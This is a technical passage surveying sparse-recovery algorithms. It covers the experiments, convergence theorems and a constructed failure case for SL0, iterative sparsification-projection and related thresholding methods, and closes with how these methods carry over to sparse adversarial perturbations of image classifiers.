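Minimising the L1 norm also solves this system, since (0, 0, 1) has an L1 norm of 1 and every other solution has a larger one. SL0 is therefore worth using only if, on larger problems, it is faster than L1 minimisation or finds sparse solutions that L1 minimisation does not.

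### Speed and accuracy on random systems

Mohimani and colleagues tested SL0 on random systems with 400 equations and 1,000 unknowns. Each unknown had a 10% chance of being non-zero, so about 100 were, and the right-hand side contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. SL0 used seven values of σ from 1 down to 0.01, with three steps at each. They compared it with ℓ1-magic, a linear-programming solver for the L1 problem, and FOCUSS, which solves a series of reweighted least-squares problems.

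The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures accuracy in decibels as 20 log₁₀(‖s‖₂/‖s − ŝ‖₂), where s is the true vector and ŝ is the estimate. An SNR of 20 dB means that the error's norm is 10% of the true vector's, and 40 dB means 1%.

| Measure | SL0 | Linear programming | FOCUSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one run | 0.227 s | 30.1 s | 20.6 s |
| Average SNR, 100 runs | 30.85 dB | 26.70 dB | 20.44 dB |
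| Lowest SNR in any run | 16.30 dB | 18.37 dB | 10.82 dB |
| Runs above 20 dB | 99 | 99 | 49 |
| Average SNR with noise in the zero elements too | 25.93 dB | 22.15 dB | 18.24 dB |

SL0's average error was about 2.9% of the vector's length, compared with 4.6% for linear programming. But SL0's results varied more, and its worst run was worse than linear programming's worst. One would expect this from a method that usually finds the right minimum but isn't guaranteed to, although one bad run in a hundred is weak evidence.

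The speed advantage needs more caution. The times were measured in MATLAB 7 on a 1.67 GHz AMD Sempron processor with 512 MB of memory, and ℓ1-magic dates from 2005. Firouzi, Farivar and colleagues (2008), in *Approximate Sparse Decomposition Based on Smoothed l0-Norm*, timed a faster L1 solver, GPSR, on systems of the same size. GPSR took 3.156 seconds and SL0 took 0.242, so SL0 was about 13 times faster, compared with about 130 times in the original test. GPSR solves a slightly different problem, in which As need only be close to x, but the comparison still suggests that much of the original gap came from the choice of solver. Neither test shows how SL0 would compare with a current L1 solver on current hardware.

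SL0 is even faster per system when it solves many systems that share the same matrix together, as in source separation, where each moment of a recording gives a new right-hand side. Mohimani and colleagues solved 10,000 such systems together at 38 milliseconds per system.

### How sparse the solution must be

A slower schedule lets SL0 recover vectors with more non-zero elements. With exactly k of the 1,000 elements non-zero, linear programming failed once k reached about 100. SL0 failed at about the same point with c = 0.5, at about 150 with c = 0.8 and at about 180 with c = 0.95. The theoretical limit is 200, half the number of equations, beyond which the sparsest solution may not be unique.

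Going from σ = 1 to 0.01 takes about 7 reductions at c = 0.5, 21 at c = 0.8 and 90 at c = 0.95. Even the slowest schedule would have taken only about three seconds on the original machine, a tenth of the time linear programming took. SL0's recovery at k = 150 is a stronger argument for it than speed, since a faster L1 solver would still fail there. SL0's weakness is that the user has to choose c, and the value needed depends on k, which is usually unknown.

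SL0's standard settings did worse in an independent test. Oxvig, Pedersen and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Smoothed l0 Norm in Compressive Sensing Using Adaptive Parameter Selection*, ran SL0 with c = 0.5, μ = 1 and three steps per σ on noiseless systems with 800 unknowns. When there were fewer than 0.8 equations per unknown, SL0 recovered less than iterative hard thresholding, a simple greedy method that usually does worse than L1 minimisation. Their results could differ from the earlier ones because they counted a recovery as successful only if its SNR was above 40 dB, used a smaller μ, and included vectors whose non-zero elements were all 1 or −1, which are especially hard to recover.

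Better settings closed the gap. Increasing the number of steps by at least half at each reduction of σ brought SL0 between iterative hard thresholding and L1 minimisation. A more elaborate schedule matched or beat the theoretical limit for L1 minimisation across the range:

- The first σ is the largest starting element divided by 2.75 times the ratio of equations to unknowns, and c is 0.7.
- μ is 0.001 for the first three values of σ, then 0.05 and 0.06, and 1.4 from then on.
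- The number of steps starts at 2 and grows by a factor of 1.9 with each reduction, but SL0 moves on early if s has almost stopped changing.

Oxvig and colleagues found these numbers by trial and error on random matrices. Their results show that SL0 can outperform L1 minimisation, but a user with a different kind of matrix might have to repeat the search. Mohimani and colleagues had described SL0 as not very sensitive to its parameters, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect.

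### Noise

Mohimani and colleagues also varied the noise in x. Linear programming was more accurate when the standard deviation was below about 0.02, and SL0 was more accurate above that. This boundary is a little puzzling, because SL0 had the higher average SNR at 0.01 in their main experiment. With no noise, linear programming did better partly because it can solve the equations almost exactly, whereas SL0's error shrinks in proportion to the last σ, which they set to 0.005.

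Both methods insist on As = x, which makes little sense when x is noisy. Firouzi and colleagues replaced the equations with a penalty and minimised

(smoothed count) + λ‖As − x‖₂²

The more noise there is, the smaller λ should be. They fitted the rule λ ≈ 1/(0.007 + 3.5v), where v is the variance of the noise. This version was more accurate than plain SL0 once the standard deviation exceeded 0.02, but it took 2.062 seconds, over eight times as long. It was only about a third faster than GPSR, but also more accurate except at low noise.

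Morita and Ohzeki (2026), in *Sparse Signal Recovery Using Log-Sum Regularization and Adaptive Smoothing*, report similarly mixed results for a related penalty, which adds log(1 + |s|/ε) for each element, where ε plays a role similar to σ. Their algorithm keeps ε just large enough that a small change in the data never makes an element jump. Without noise, this penalty recovered sparse vectors exactly from fewer equations than the L1 norm needs. With a noise variance of 0.01, their theory predicts a smaller error than with the L1 norm mainly when there are few non-zero elements or many equations, and a larger error when there are many non-zero elements and few equations. They suggest that in the second case the L1 norm's shrinking of large elements, normally a drawback, may help by damping the noise.

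### What happens if every search succeeds

The main SL0 theorem assumes that any m columns of A are linearly independent, where m is the number of equations. The system As = x then has at most one solution with at most m/2 non-zero elements. If there were two, their difference v would have at most m non-zero elements and satisfy Av = 0. Since any m columns are independent, v must be 0, so the two solutions are the same. Mohimani and colleagues prove that, as σ tends to 0, the global minimiser of the smoothed count tends to this sparsest solution.

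The proof has three steps. The sparsest solution s* has a smoothed count of at most k, so the minimiser ŝ must have one of at most k too, which is no more than m − k. An element larger than σ√(2 ln n) adds almost 1 to the count, so ŝ can have at most m − k such elements. The difference ŝ − s* then has at most m large elements. Because A(ŝ − s*) = 0 and any m columns are independent, the small elements of the difference limit the size of the large ones, and the whole difference must be small:

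‖ŝ − s*‖₂ < (M + 1) n σ √(2 ln n)

Here n is the number of unknowns, A's columns have unit length, and M is a constant that grows as some set of m or fewer columns comes closer to being linearly dependent. Computing M requires checking every such set, which is impractical for a large matrix.

This condition on k is much weaker than the one for L1 minimisation. With 400 equations, it covers every vector with up to 200 non-zero elements. But the error bound is very loose. For 1,000 unknowns and a final σ of 0.01, it is more than 37, while the vectors in the experiments had norms of only about 10. The bound proves that the error goes to zero as σ does, but it does not explain the accuracy SL0 achieves in practice.

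The same error bound holds for any solution with a smoothed count of at most m − k, not just the exact minimum. Mohimani and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that repeats the steps at each σ until the count drops below m/2. If the variant finishes, its answer satisfies the bound, but it may run forever if the search gets stuck in a local minimum where the count is above m/2.

A similar theorem covers noise. If the noise in x has length at most ε and k is below m/2, there is a σ proportional to ε for which the global minimiser's error is at most a constant times ε. The constant includes a factor of n²/(m − 2k), so it is large for big systems and grows without limit as k approaches m/2.

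Both theorems assume that SL0 finds the global minimum, or at least a point with a low enough smoothed count. They don't establish whether taking gradient steps while decreasing σ will reach such a point.

### A system that SL0 gets wrong

A small change to the earlier system is enough to make SL0 fail. Let the equations be

s₁ + 0.4s₃ = 0.4 and s₂ + 0.4s₃ = 0.4

The solutions are now (0.4(1 − t), 0.4(1 − t), t), and the sparsest is again (0, 0, 1). Any two columns are independent and k = 1 is half the number of equations, so the theorem applies.

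L1 minimisation returns (0.4, 0.4, 0), whose L1 norm is 0.8, compared with 1 for the sparsest solution. SL0 starts at t = 0.242, which is the vector (0.303, 0.303, 0.242), and moves towards the same wrong answer. With the schedule that solved the earlier system, t falls to 0.227 at σ = 0.5, 0.156 at σ = 0.25 and 0.019 at σ = 0.125.

No other schedule helps. Write u = 0.4(1 − t) for the first two elements. One iteration changes t by

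μ (0.8u exp(−u²/2σ²) − t exp(−t²/2σ²)) / 1.32

At the start, 0.8u and t are both 0.242. Since u is larger than t, u's exponential factor is smaller, so t falls for any σ. The same comparison shows that, for μ up to 1, t can later rise towards 0.242 but never exceed it. Mohimani and colleagues left open whether some system would trap SL0 under every sequence of σ. This system does so with the usual start and μ no greater than 1.

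Graduated non-convexity fails here because the global minimum jumps from one valley to another as σ decreases, and a search that moves in small steps cannot follow it. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed count is lowest near t = 0.23, where it is 0.45, compared with 0.86 at t = 1. At σ = 0.25, it is lowest near t = 1, where it is 1.00, while the valley that SL0 is following has a minimum of 1.37. Lowering σ more slowly would not help, because SL0 would still follow the wrong valley.

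The cause here is the short third column, which forces s₃ to be large. Rescaling that column to length 1 changes the sparsest solution to (0, 0, 0.57), which both SL0 and L1 minimisation find. Mohimani and colleagues scaled all columns to length 1 in their experiments, so their random systems did not have this particular problem.

### A guarantee for the whole search

*Sparse Recovery using Smoothed l0 (SL0)* (Mohimani, Babaie-Zadeh and colleagues, 2010) gives conditions under which the search itself is guaranteed to succeed, which the earlier theorem does not. It replaces the Gaussian curve with one made of pieces of parabolas, whose curvature is easier to control.

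Their condition uses a number γ. Take any non-zero vector v with Av = 0, choose q positions, and divide the sum of the squares of v in those positions by the sum of the squares elsewhere. The largest ratio obtainable in this way is γ. It resembles the null space property for the L1 norm, with squares in place of absolute values. SL0 succeeds if, for some q up to m,

k < K, where K = q / (2 + 2γ)

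The solutions with a smoothed count of at most K form a convex region, and the smoothed count is convex throughout it. A search that starts inside this region therefore cannot get trapped, and it ends at a count of at most k. Lowering σ raises the count again, but if the reduction is small enough, the count stays below K and the next search also starts inside the region. It is enough to multiply σ each time by

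c = 2n / (2n + K − k)

The first σ must be large enough for the least-squares solution to lie in the region, and the paper gives a formula for this σ. It also derives a step size and a finite number of steps per σ, and extends the result to noisy equations. For large random Gaussian matrices with a fixed ratio of equations to unknowns, the running time grows as n².

These guaranteed settings are far more cautious than the ones people use, and Mohimani and colleagues call them "excessively pessimistic". With 1,000 unknowns and K − k = 1, c is 0.9995, and getting from σ = 1 to 0.01 takes about 9,200 reductions instead of 7. The condition on k is just as strict. For large Gaussian matrices with 0.4 equations per unknown, the paper's formula guarantees success only up to about 0.00009n non-zero elements, so a system would need more than 11,000 unknowns for the guarantee to cover even one non-zero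 element. In the experiments, SL0 recovered solutions with 100 to 180 non-zero elements out of 1,000. Both of the small systems above also fail the condition, with K equal to 0.33 and 0.12 when it would have to exceed 1, although SL0 solves one of them easily.

Chen and Gu (2012), in *The Convergence Guarantees of a Non-convex Approach for Sparse Recovery*, reach a related result for a different algorithm and a family of penalties that rise sharply from zero, such as 1 − exp(−|s|/σ). Their algorithm converges if the penalty is close enough to convex, and the farther the starting point is from the sparse solution, the closer to convex the penalty must be. The result does not cover SL0, whose Gaussian curve is flat at zero, but the two small systems are consistent with it. SL0 solves the system where the starting point is 0.58 from the sparsest solution and gets the wrong answer for the one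 where the distance is 0.87.

Chen and Gu also compare the penalties in their family with the L1 norm, assuming that the global minimum can be found. For any particular sparse vector, a sharp enough bounded penalty recovers it to any desired accuracy under a much weaker condition on A than L1 minimisation needs. But if the penalty is fixed in advance and must work for every vector with k non-zero elements, it needs the same condition on A as the L1 norm.

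## Iterative sparsification-projection: alternating a threshold with a projection

SL0's gradient step works rather like a threshold. In *Iterative sparsification-projection*, Sadeghi and Babaie-Zadeh (2016) used this resemblance to build a family of algorithms called iterative sparsification-projection (ISP). They rederived SL0 as a shrinking rule followed by a projection, then allowed other shrinking rules in place of the gradient step. Some versions use the exact L0 norm and need no smoothing.

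### Thresholds from penalties

A proximal mapping turns a penalty into a shrinking rule. Given a vector v and a penalty g, it returns the vector u that minimises

½‖u − v‖₂² + g(u)

The first part keeps u close to v, and the second favours a low penalty. If the penalty is a sum over elements, one can solve for each element separately.

With g(u) = λ‖u‖₀, the mapping either keeps an element v, which adds λ to the objective, or sets it to zero, which adds v²/2. It therefore applies hard thresholding, leaving elements with magnitude above √(2λ) unchanged and setting the rest to zero. For λ = 0.125, the threshold is 0.5. An element of 0.6 is kept because setting it to zero would add 0.18, which is more than λ, while an element of 0.4 is set to zero because this adds only 0.08.

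With g(u) = λ‖u‖₁ and v positive, the derivative of the cost for u > 0 is u − v + λ, which is zero at u = v − λ. If v is below λ, the cost rises as u moves away from zero, so the minimum is at u = 0. This rule is called soft thresholding, and it moves every element towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. The elastic-net attack applies the same rule to its perturbations. With λ = 0.5, an element of 0.6 becomes 0.1 and an element of 2 becomes 1.5, so even elements that clearly belong in the solution lose part of their value.

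### SL0's gradient step as a threshold

For a smooth penalty g, the proximal mapping takes a point v to a point u that satisfies u = v − ∇g(u). A gradient step computes v − ∇g(v) instead, which is nearly the same if the gradient changes little between v and u. In this sense, SL0's gradient step approximates the proximal mapping of the smoothed count.

Sadeghi and Babaie-Zadeh write the exponent as −s²/σ², without the factor of 2, so their σ is √2 times the one in Mohimani and colleagues' formula. With the longest step that their convergence result allows, each element s becomes

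s(1 − exp(−s²/σ²))

They argued that this rule behaves like hard thresholding. In *Sparse Signal Recovery Using Iterative Proximal Projection*, Ghayem, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) point out that the argument holds only for small σ, and that the rule blends hard and soft thresholding for any σ.

To compare the rules, one needs a soft threshold λ that matches a given σ. The SL0 rule subtracts s·exp(−s²/σ²) from a positive element s. This amount is largest at s = σ/√2, where it equals

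λ = σ/√(2e) ≈ 0.43σ

Soft thresholding subtracts λ from every element above λ. With this choice the two curves touch at s = σ/√2, and the SL0 rule never subtracts more than λ. The table uses a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to σ = 1.17.

| Element before | After soft thresholding | After the SL0 step | After hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
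| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.89 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.47 | 2.5 |

The SL0 step stays close to soft thresholding for elements up to about twice the threshold, and is within about 1% of hard thresholding by five times the threshold. Unlike soft and hard thresholding, it never sets a non-zero element exactly to zero.

### The algorithm

ISP works as follows:

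1. Start from an initial guess, such as the least-squares solution, and a high threshold.
2. Sparsify the vector with the chosen rule at the current threshold.
3. Project the result onto the admissible set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at the same threshold until the vector almost stops changing.
5. Lower the threshold and go back to step 2 with the current vector. Stop when the threshold is small enough.

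SL0 is the member of the family that uses the SL0 rule in step 2, with σ setting the threshold.

Alternating hard thresholding with projection also solves the three-unknown system that SL0 solved, whose solutions are (1 − t, 1 − t, t), with the sparsest at t = 1. The method starts from the least-squares solution, (0.333, 0.333, 0.667). Thresholding at 0.5 changes this to (0, 0, 0.667), and projection then gives (0.111, 0.111, 0.889). The value of t therefore rises from 0.667 to 0.889, then to 0.963 and 0.988, as each round reduces the distance to the sparsest solution to a third of its previous value.

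The threshold has to take a value between 0.333 and 0.667 at some point. Above 0.667, it sets all three elements to zero, and projecting the zero vector gives the least-squares solution again, so starting too high only adds iterations. Below 0.333, it leaves every element unchanged, and the algorithm stays where it started. Lowering the threshold too fast can therefore ruin the result. Starting at 2 and halving gives 2, 1 and 0.5, which works. Multiplying by 0.4 instead gives 2, 0.8 and 0.32, which skips the useful range, and the algorithm never moves.

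Soft thresholding does not get stuck here, but it converges to a biased value. With a threshold of λ = 0.5, t rises to 0.722, then 0.741, and converges to 0.75, because every round lowers the third element by 0.5. In general, t converges to 1 − λ/2, so λ must approach zero for t to approach 1.

Since each round ends with a projection, the final vector usually has small non-zero values where the sparse solution has zeros. A user who needs exact zeros has to threshold the vector once more, and the equations then hold only approximately.

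### Projecting when the data are noisy

When x is noisy, an exact projection spreads the noise over all the elements. Sadeghi and Babaie-Zadeh therefore propose a robust projection onto the set of all vectors s with ‖As − x‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is an estimate of the size of the noise.

If the sparsified vector v already lies within this tolerance, the projection leaves it alone, including its zeros. Otherwise it moves v just far enough to reach the edge of the set:

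s = v − Aᵀ(AAᵀ + κI)⁻¹(Av − x)

Here I is the identity matrix, and κ is the positive number that makes the remaining error exactly ε. With κ = 0, this is SL0's ordinary projection. κ generally has no direct formula, so the projection needs an inner search to find it and takes more computation than SL0's.

Suppose the equation is s₁ + 2s₂ = 2 and thresholding has produced (0, 0.8), which makes the left side 1.6. The exact projection is (0.08, 0.96). With ε = 0.1, the robust projection is (0.06, 0.92), which makes the left side 1.9. With ε = 0.5, (0, 0.8) is already within the tolerance, so the projection leaves it sparse.

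### The same loop from a penalty

Ghayem and colleagues arrived at almost the same algorithm from an explicit optimisation problem. Their method, iterative proximal projection (IPP), uses two copies of the unknown vector, a sparse one z and an admissible one s, and penalises the distance between them:

minimise ‖z‖₀ + ‖s − z‖₂² / 2α over z and s, subject to s being admissible

For a fixed s, the best z is s after hard thresholding at √(2α). For a fixed z, the best s is the projection of z onto the admissible set. ISP with hard thresholding alternates between these two steps, neither of which can raise the objective. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.125, and the objective falls from 1.89 to 1.30, 1.10 and 1.03 over the first four half-steps. Lowering α increases the penalty on the gap between the copies, which pushes them towards a vector that is both sparse and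 admissible.

IPP adds extrapolation, a common way to speed up such algorithms. Before thresholding, it moves s further along its last change, to

s + w(s − previous s)

where w is a weight of zero or more. IPP also accepts any penalty whose proximal mapping is easy to compute. Ghayem and colleagues got their best results with the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty, which comes from statistics. Its rule is soft thresholding for elements up to 2λ and no change for elements above aλ, with a straight line in between. A value of a just above 2 makes the transition abrupt, and as a grows without limit the rule becomes soft thresholding.

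### What the convergence proofs cover

The convergence results for ISP and IPP apply to the loop at one fixed threshold. Ghayem and colleagues argue that this is enough, because the earlier thresholds only provide a good start for the last one. The weakness is the kind of point the loop reaches.

For SL0 and other smooth versions of ISP, the guaranteed result is a critical point of the smoothed count on the admissible set, where no small admissible move changes the count to first order. This point may be a local minimum or a saddle point. The guarantee requires a step size of μ₀σ² with μ₀ at most ½. The gradient of the smoothed count changes fastest at zero, at a rate of 2/σ² in this scaling, and the largest allowed step size, σ²/2, is the reciprocal of that rate.

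In the original scaling, μ₀ ≤ ½ means μ ≤ 1, but Mohimani and colleagues used μ = 2.5 in their experiments. Projected gradient descent lowers a smooth objective for steps up to twice that limit, which still allows only μ < 2. The proof therefore does not apply to the experiments that established SL0's speed and accuracy. At μ = 2.5, a step flips the sign of any element with magnitude below about 0.67σ and enlarges it, so 0.1σ becomes −0.15σ. Long steps do help early on. In the three-unknown system, one step at σ = 0.5 takes t from 0.667 to 0.883 with μ = 2.5, but only to 0.753 with μ = 1. The overshoot is also proportional to σ, which may be why it did little harm in a search that lowers σ after every three steps.

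Ghayem and colleagues prove that IPP converges to a critical point of the two-copy objective, at a rate that depends on the objective's shape near that point. One step of the proof treats the admissible set as bounded, but the set is unbounded when there are fewer equations than unknowns. The theorem therefore also needs to assume that the vectors stay bounded.

The theorem also allows less extrapolation than the experiments used. It covers a version of IPP that scales both half-steps by factors that the paper suggests setting to about 0.99. With those factors, w must be below about 0.01, but the main simulations used w = 0.95. The corresponding result for smooth ISP with extrapolation requires w below 0.5.

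A critical point need not be sparse. At a threshold of 0.3, hard thresholding leaves the start (0.333, 0.333, 0.667) unchanged, so the algorithm has converged in the theorem's sense to a vector with no zeros. A critical point can also have zeros in the wrong places. The system on which SL0 failed has solutions (0.4(1 − t), 0.4(1 − t), t), with the sparsest at t = 1, and the start is (0.303, 0.303, 0.242). A threshold between 0.242 and 0.303 removes the third element, the only nonzero element of the sparsest solution, and t falls towards 0. A higher threshold returns the vector to the start, and a lower one changes nothing. Hard-threshold ISP without extrapolation therefore fails on this system for every sequence of thresholds.

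Zhu (2021) studies the soft version in *A convergence analysis for iterative sparsification projection with soft-thresholding*. Zhu proves that the loop converges to a fixed point at each threshold, using the fact that neither soft thresholding nor the projection can move two vectors further apart. The fixed point at the last threshold is a critical point of the objective if that threshold meets a further condition. With the L1 norm as the penalty, the objective is convex, so a critical point is a global minimum. However, minimising an L1 objective loses the advantage of counting nonzero entries. On the system where SL0 fails, soft-threshold ISP settles at t = 0.8λ for small λ, so it approaches the L1 solution (0.4, 0.4, 0) as λ shrinks.

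Cleju and Ciocoiu (2019), in *Spectrum Insensitive Sparse Recovery with Iterative Affine Projections*, prove that a close relative of ISP converges to the true sparse vector, which is a stronger result. Their algorithm keeps the k largest elements, where k is the known number of non-zero elements, and then projects onto the solutions of the equations. Let s* be the true vector, s the current one and v the result of keeping k elements. Because v is the closest vector to s with k non-zero elements, it is at least as close to s as s* is, so v is at most twice as far from s* as s was. If the projection then more than halves the distance to s*, the error shrinks in every round.

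Whether it does depends on a restricted isometry constant r, computed after replacing the equations with equivalent ones whose coefficient rows are orthonormal. Cleju and Ciocoiu require r < ½ because they take the projection to multiply the distance by at most r. The correct factor is √r, so their argument needs r < ¼. For m equations in n unknowns with orthonormal rows, r is at least 1 − m/n, so the guarantee can apply only when there are more than three equations for every four unknowns. The usual test systems have 400 equations for 1,000 unknowns, which is far too few.

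### Iterative hard thresholding and other relatives

ISP is easy to confuse with iterative hard thresholding (IHT), which Blumensath and Davies (2008) applied to compressed sensing. IHT repeats

s ← H(s − μAᵀ(As − x))

where H is hard thresholding. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* treats the version that keeps the k largest elements as gradient descent on the equation error, followed by a projection onto the non-convex set of vectors with at most k non-zero elements. Every vector that IHT produces is exactly sparse, and the algorithm works to reduce the error in the equations. ISP satisfies the equations (or the noise tolerance) after every round and works to reduce the small elements.

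The two are closer than this suggests. If z is the vector after thresholding, ISP with exact equations repeats

z ← H(z − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Az − x))

At the same threshold, ISP differs from IHT only in replacing the constant μ with (AAᵀ)⁻¹. In the three-unknown system, IHT with μ = 1/3 produces (0, 0, 0.667), (0, 0, 0.889) and (0, 0, 0.963), the same values of t as ISP. The inverse takes more computation but corrects for equations that nearly repeat one another. Cleju and Ciocoiu tested this on dictionaries of 200 vectors, some of them badly conditioned in this way. Their projection method was hardly affected, while IHT and two other algorithms recovered far fewer signals.

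Like ISP, the iterative method with adaptive thresholding (IMAT) lowers its threshold as it runs. It was originally a way to reconstruct signals with missing samples (Sharif University of Technology, *Iterative Method with Adaptive Thresholding (IMAT)*). Each update includes one thresholding step, and the threshold shrinks exponentially from one iteration to the next (Esmaeili, Asadi and Marvasti, 2016). ISP instead holds the threshold fixed for several rounds before lowering it.

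*Successive Concave Sparsity Approximation for Compressed Sensing* (2015) introduces SCSA, an algorithm that minimises a smoothed count plus the squared equation error. It needs a weight to balance the two terms, whereas ISP needs a noise tolerance. SCSA's smoothed count uses exp(−|s|/σ), which has a sharp corner at zero. As σ falls, SCSA's threshold changes from soft to hard, while ISP's keeps the same shape and changes only in scale.

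### How well the thresholds recover sparse vectors

Ghayem and colleagues tested IPP on random systems with 400 equations and 1,000 unknowns, averaging 300 runs for each setting. The non-zero elements had Gaussian values and random positions. IPP used 300 thresholds, starting at three times the largest element of the least-squares solution.

With 200 non-zero elements, no noise and extrapolation, the SCAD rule had an average SNR about 150 dB higher than the SL0 rule and about 250 dB higher than hard thresholding. An SNR of 60 dB, or an error of 0.1%, already counted as success, so gaps this large reflect how often each rule recovered the vector at all. Without extrapolation, all three rules stayed below 50 dB. Extrapolation therefore improved the solutions as well as speeding up the search.

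The next table compares IPP with three other algorithms. GOMP is a greedy method that adds several elements at a time, EM-GM-AMP estimates the statistical distribution of the elements as it runs, and SCSA-FIT is an accelerated SCSA. The figures are average seconds to reach an SNR of 100 dB without noise, and a dash means the algorithm did not reach 100 dB.

| Algorithm | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 150 | k = 200 |
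|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPP with SCAD, w = 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | – |
| IPP with SCAD, w = 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| GOMP | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.27 | – |
| EM-GM-AMP | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.61 | – |
| SCSA-FIT | – | – | – | – |

GOMP is the better choice when few elements are non-zero, and IPP is better when many are. IPP succeeded with 210 non-zero elements, more than half the number of equations. This is possible because the limit of 200 applies to a guarantee that covers every possible vector, and a random vector above that limit can still be the only solution that sparse.

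Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Ghayem and colleagues chose a and w by trying values on the same kind of random systems, while most of the other algorithms ran with settings recommended in earlier papers. The best value of a was large, about 25 without noise and 30 with it. At a = 25, an element ten times the threshold is still reduced by 0.65 times the threshold, so the rule shifts very gradually from soft to hard thresholding as elements grow. Hard thresholding did worst of the three rules at k = 200, even though it is the exact proximal mapping of the L0 norm.

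*L0Soft* (Sadeghi, Ghayem and colleagues, 2019) combines counting with soft thresholding in another way. The L0 norm of s equals the L1 norm of its signs, which are −1, 0 or 1. L0Soft replaces each sign with the smooth function tanh(βs), applies soft thresholding to a separate vector that tracks these values, and then updates s with a gradient step and a projection. The tests keep β at 5, so an element of 0.1 always counts as 0.46 and an element of 0.5 as 0.99. On random systems of the same size, L0Soft, hard-threshold ISP and SL0 all did much better than IHT, especially with many non-zero elements. L0Soft was the most accurate of the three when the vector was least sparse.

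The differences are much smaller on photographs, which are only approximately sparse. Ghayem and colleagues reconstructed three test images from random measurements of 8 × 8 blocks, with 10% to 40% as many measurements as pixels. IPP with extrapolation was the most accurate in all 12 cases, beating the best competitor by 0.03 to 1.15 dB. Without extrapolation, it was less accurate than at least one competitor in five of the 12. On CIFAR-10 images, L0Soft was 2 to 3 dB more accurate than ISP and SL0 in some cases, with a similar running time. IHT was the fastest and the least accurate.

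## Replacing linear equations with a network's decision boundary

SL0 and ISP depend on a projection that is quick to compute. After each shrinking step, a single matrix formula projects the vector back onto the solutions of As = x. In an attack, the equivalent projection would move a perturbation to the nearest one that makes the network misclassify the input, but no formula does this. Attacks therefore keep the shrinking step and replace the projection with an approximation.

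| | Solutions of As = x | Perturbations that cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Test for membership | Compute As − x | Run the network on x + δ |
| Shape | Flat and convex | Usually curved, possibly in several pieces |
| Dimensions | n − m | n |
| Nearest member | A matrix formula | No formula |
| Limits on each element | None | Between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/255 |
| Goal | Usually one particular vector | Any member with few changes |

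The error region has as many dimensions as the input space, which helps the attack. A perturbation well inside the region can change slightly in any direction and still cause an error. The attack can therefore set the perturbation's smallest elements to zero and run the network again, and the error often remains. In contrast, almost any small change to a solution of As = x breaks one of the equations, so ISP cannot remove the last small non-zero values without violating the equations slightly.

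Rounding to whole-number pixel values also disrupts sparse attacks less than dense ones. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.002. If no weight is larger than 3, rounding 20 changed elements shifts a linear score by at most 0.12, whereas rounding all 3,072 elements of a CIFAR-10 image could shift it by 18. Rounding can even help, because it removes any change smaller than half a step. Heshmati and colleagues use this to turn near-zero changes into exact zeros.

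### Projecting onto a flat model of the boundary

The closest substitute for SL0's projection is the DeepFool step. Let w be the weights at the current point and b the rise in score still needed. The nearest point on the flat boundary is then

δ + w · b / ‖w‖₂²

This is SL0's projection for a matrix A that has w as its only row.

Adding the box makes the step only slightly harder. The nearest point on the flat boundary inside the box is δ + τw clipped to the box, where τ is chosen so that the clipped result gives the required rise. In the earlier example, with weights (3, 2, 2), room (0.1, 1, 1) and a required rise of 2, starting from zero gives τ = 0.2125 and a projection of (0.1, 0.425, 0.425). The projection changes all three elements although changing one would be enough, so the sparsification step has to undo much of what the projection adds.

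The flat model can also be uninformative. Suppose that a network errs once max(0, δ₁ + δ₂ − 1) reaches 0.5, with both elements between 0 and 1. The perturbation (1, 0.5) causes an error, but at δ = 0 both derivatives are zero, and neither element has any effect alone. No ranking of single elements at the clean image would find this pair. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but their gradients do change as the image is perturbed, so Modas and colleagues rebuild the flat model after every pass of SparseFool.

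### Penalising the failure to cause an error

Many attacks give up on projection and add a loss term F, which is high while the network still predicts correctly:

minimise F(δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The box stays as a constraint because clipping can enforce it, while a loss replaces the strict requirement that the network misclassify the input. λ is hard to choose. If it is too high, the best δ is zero, and if it is too low, the attack changes more elements than it needs to. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, solve the problem repeatedly, multiplying λ by 0.9 each time, and stop when the prediction changes.

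Even a perfect solver of the penalised problem can miss the smallest perturbation. Every solution has the lowest loss possible for its number of changes, but Kanzow and Weiß point out that a perturbation with this property may not be a solution for any λ. Suppose that the lowest loss is 10 with no changes, 9 with one and 2 with two, and that the network errs once the loss is below 9.5, so one change is enough. The penalised totals are 10, 9 + λ and 2 + 2λ. The lowest total comes from changing nothing when λ is above 4 and from changing two elements when λ is below 4, so changing one element is never optimal.

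For F, Kanzow and Weiß use the log-probability of the correct class minus the sum of the log-probabilities of all the others, a choice they call heuristic. Lowering F favours raising the probability of every wrong class at once, though an error needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one. With ten classes at 10% each, F is 18.4. If one wrong class has 98%, the correct class has 1% and the other eight share the last 1%, F rises to 48.9, even though the network now misclassifies the input. Using the margin between two logits avoids this problem.

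Their solver replaces the count with a continuous expression that, unlike SL0's, is exact. Each element δᵢ gets a companion variable yᵢ ≥ 0, which must be zero whenever δᵢ is nonzero. One version adds yᵢ(yᵢ − 2) to the objective for each element. This term is 0 at yᵢ = 0 and reaches its minimum of −1 at yᵢ = 1, so every unchanged element lowers the total by exactly 1. To enforce the constraint, the solver adds α|δᵢ|yᵢ for each element and raises α until these products are nearly zero.

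This is closely related to a smoothed count. With the best yᵢ for a fixed δᵢ, each element adds 1 − (1 − α|δᵢ|/2)² when |δᵢ| is below 2/α, and 1 beyond that. Raising α narrows the curve just as lowering σ narrows SL0's, though this curve has a sharp corner at zero.

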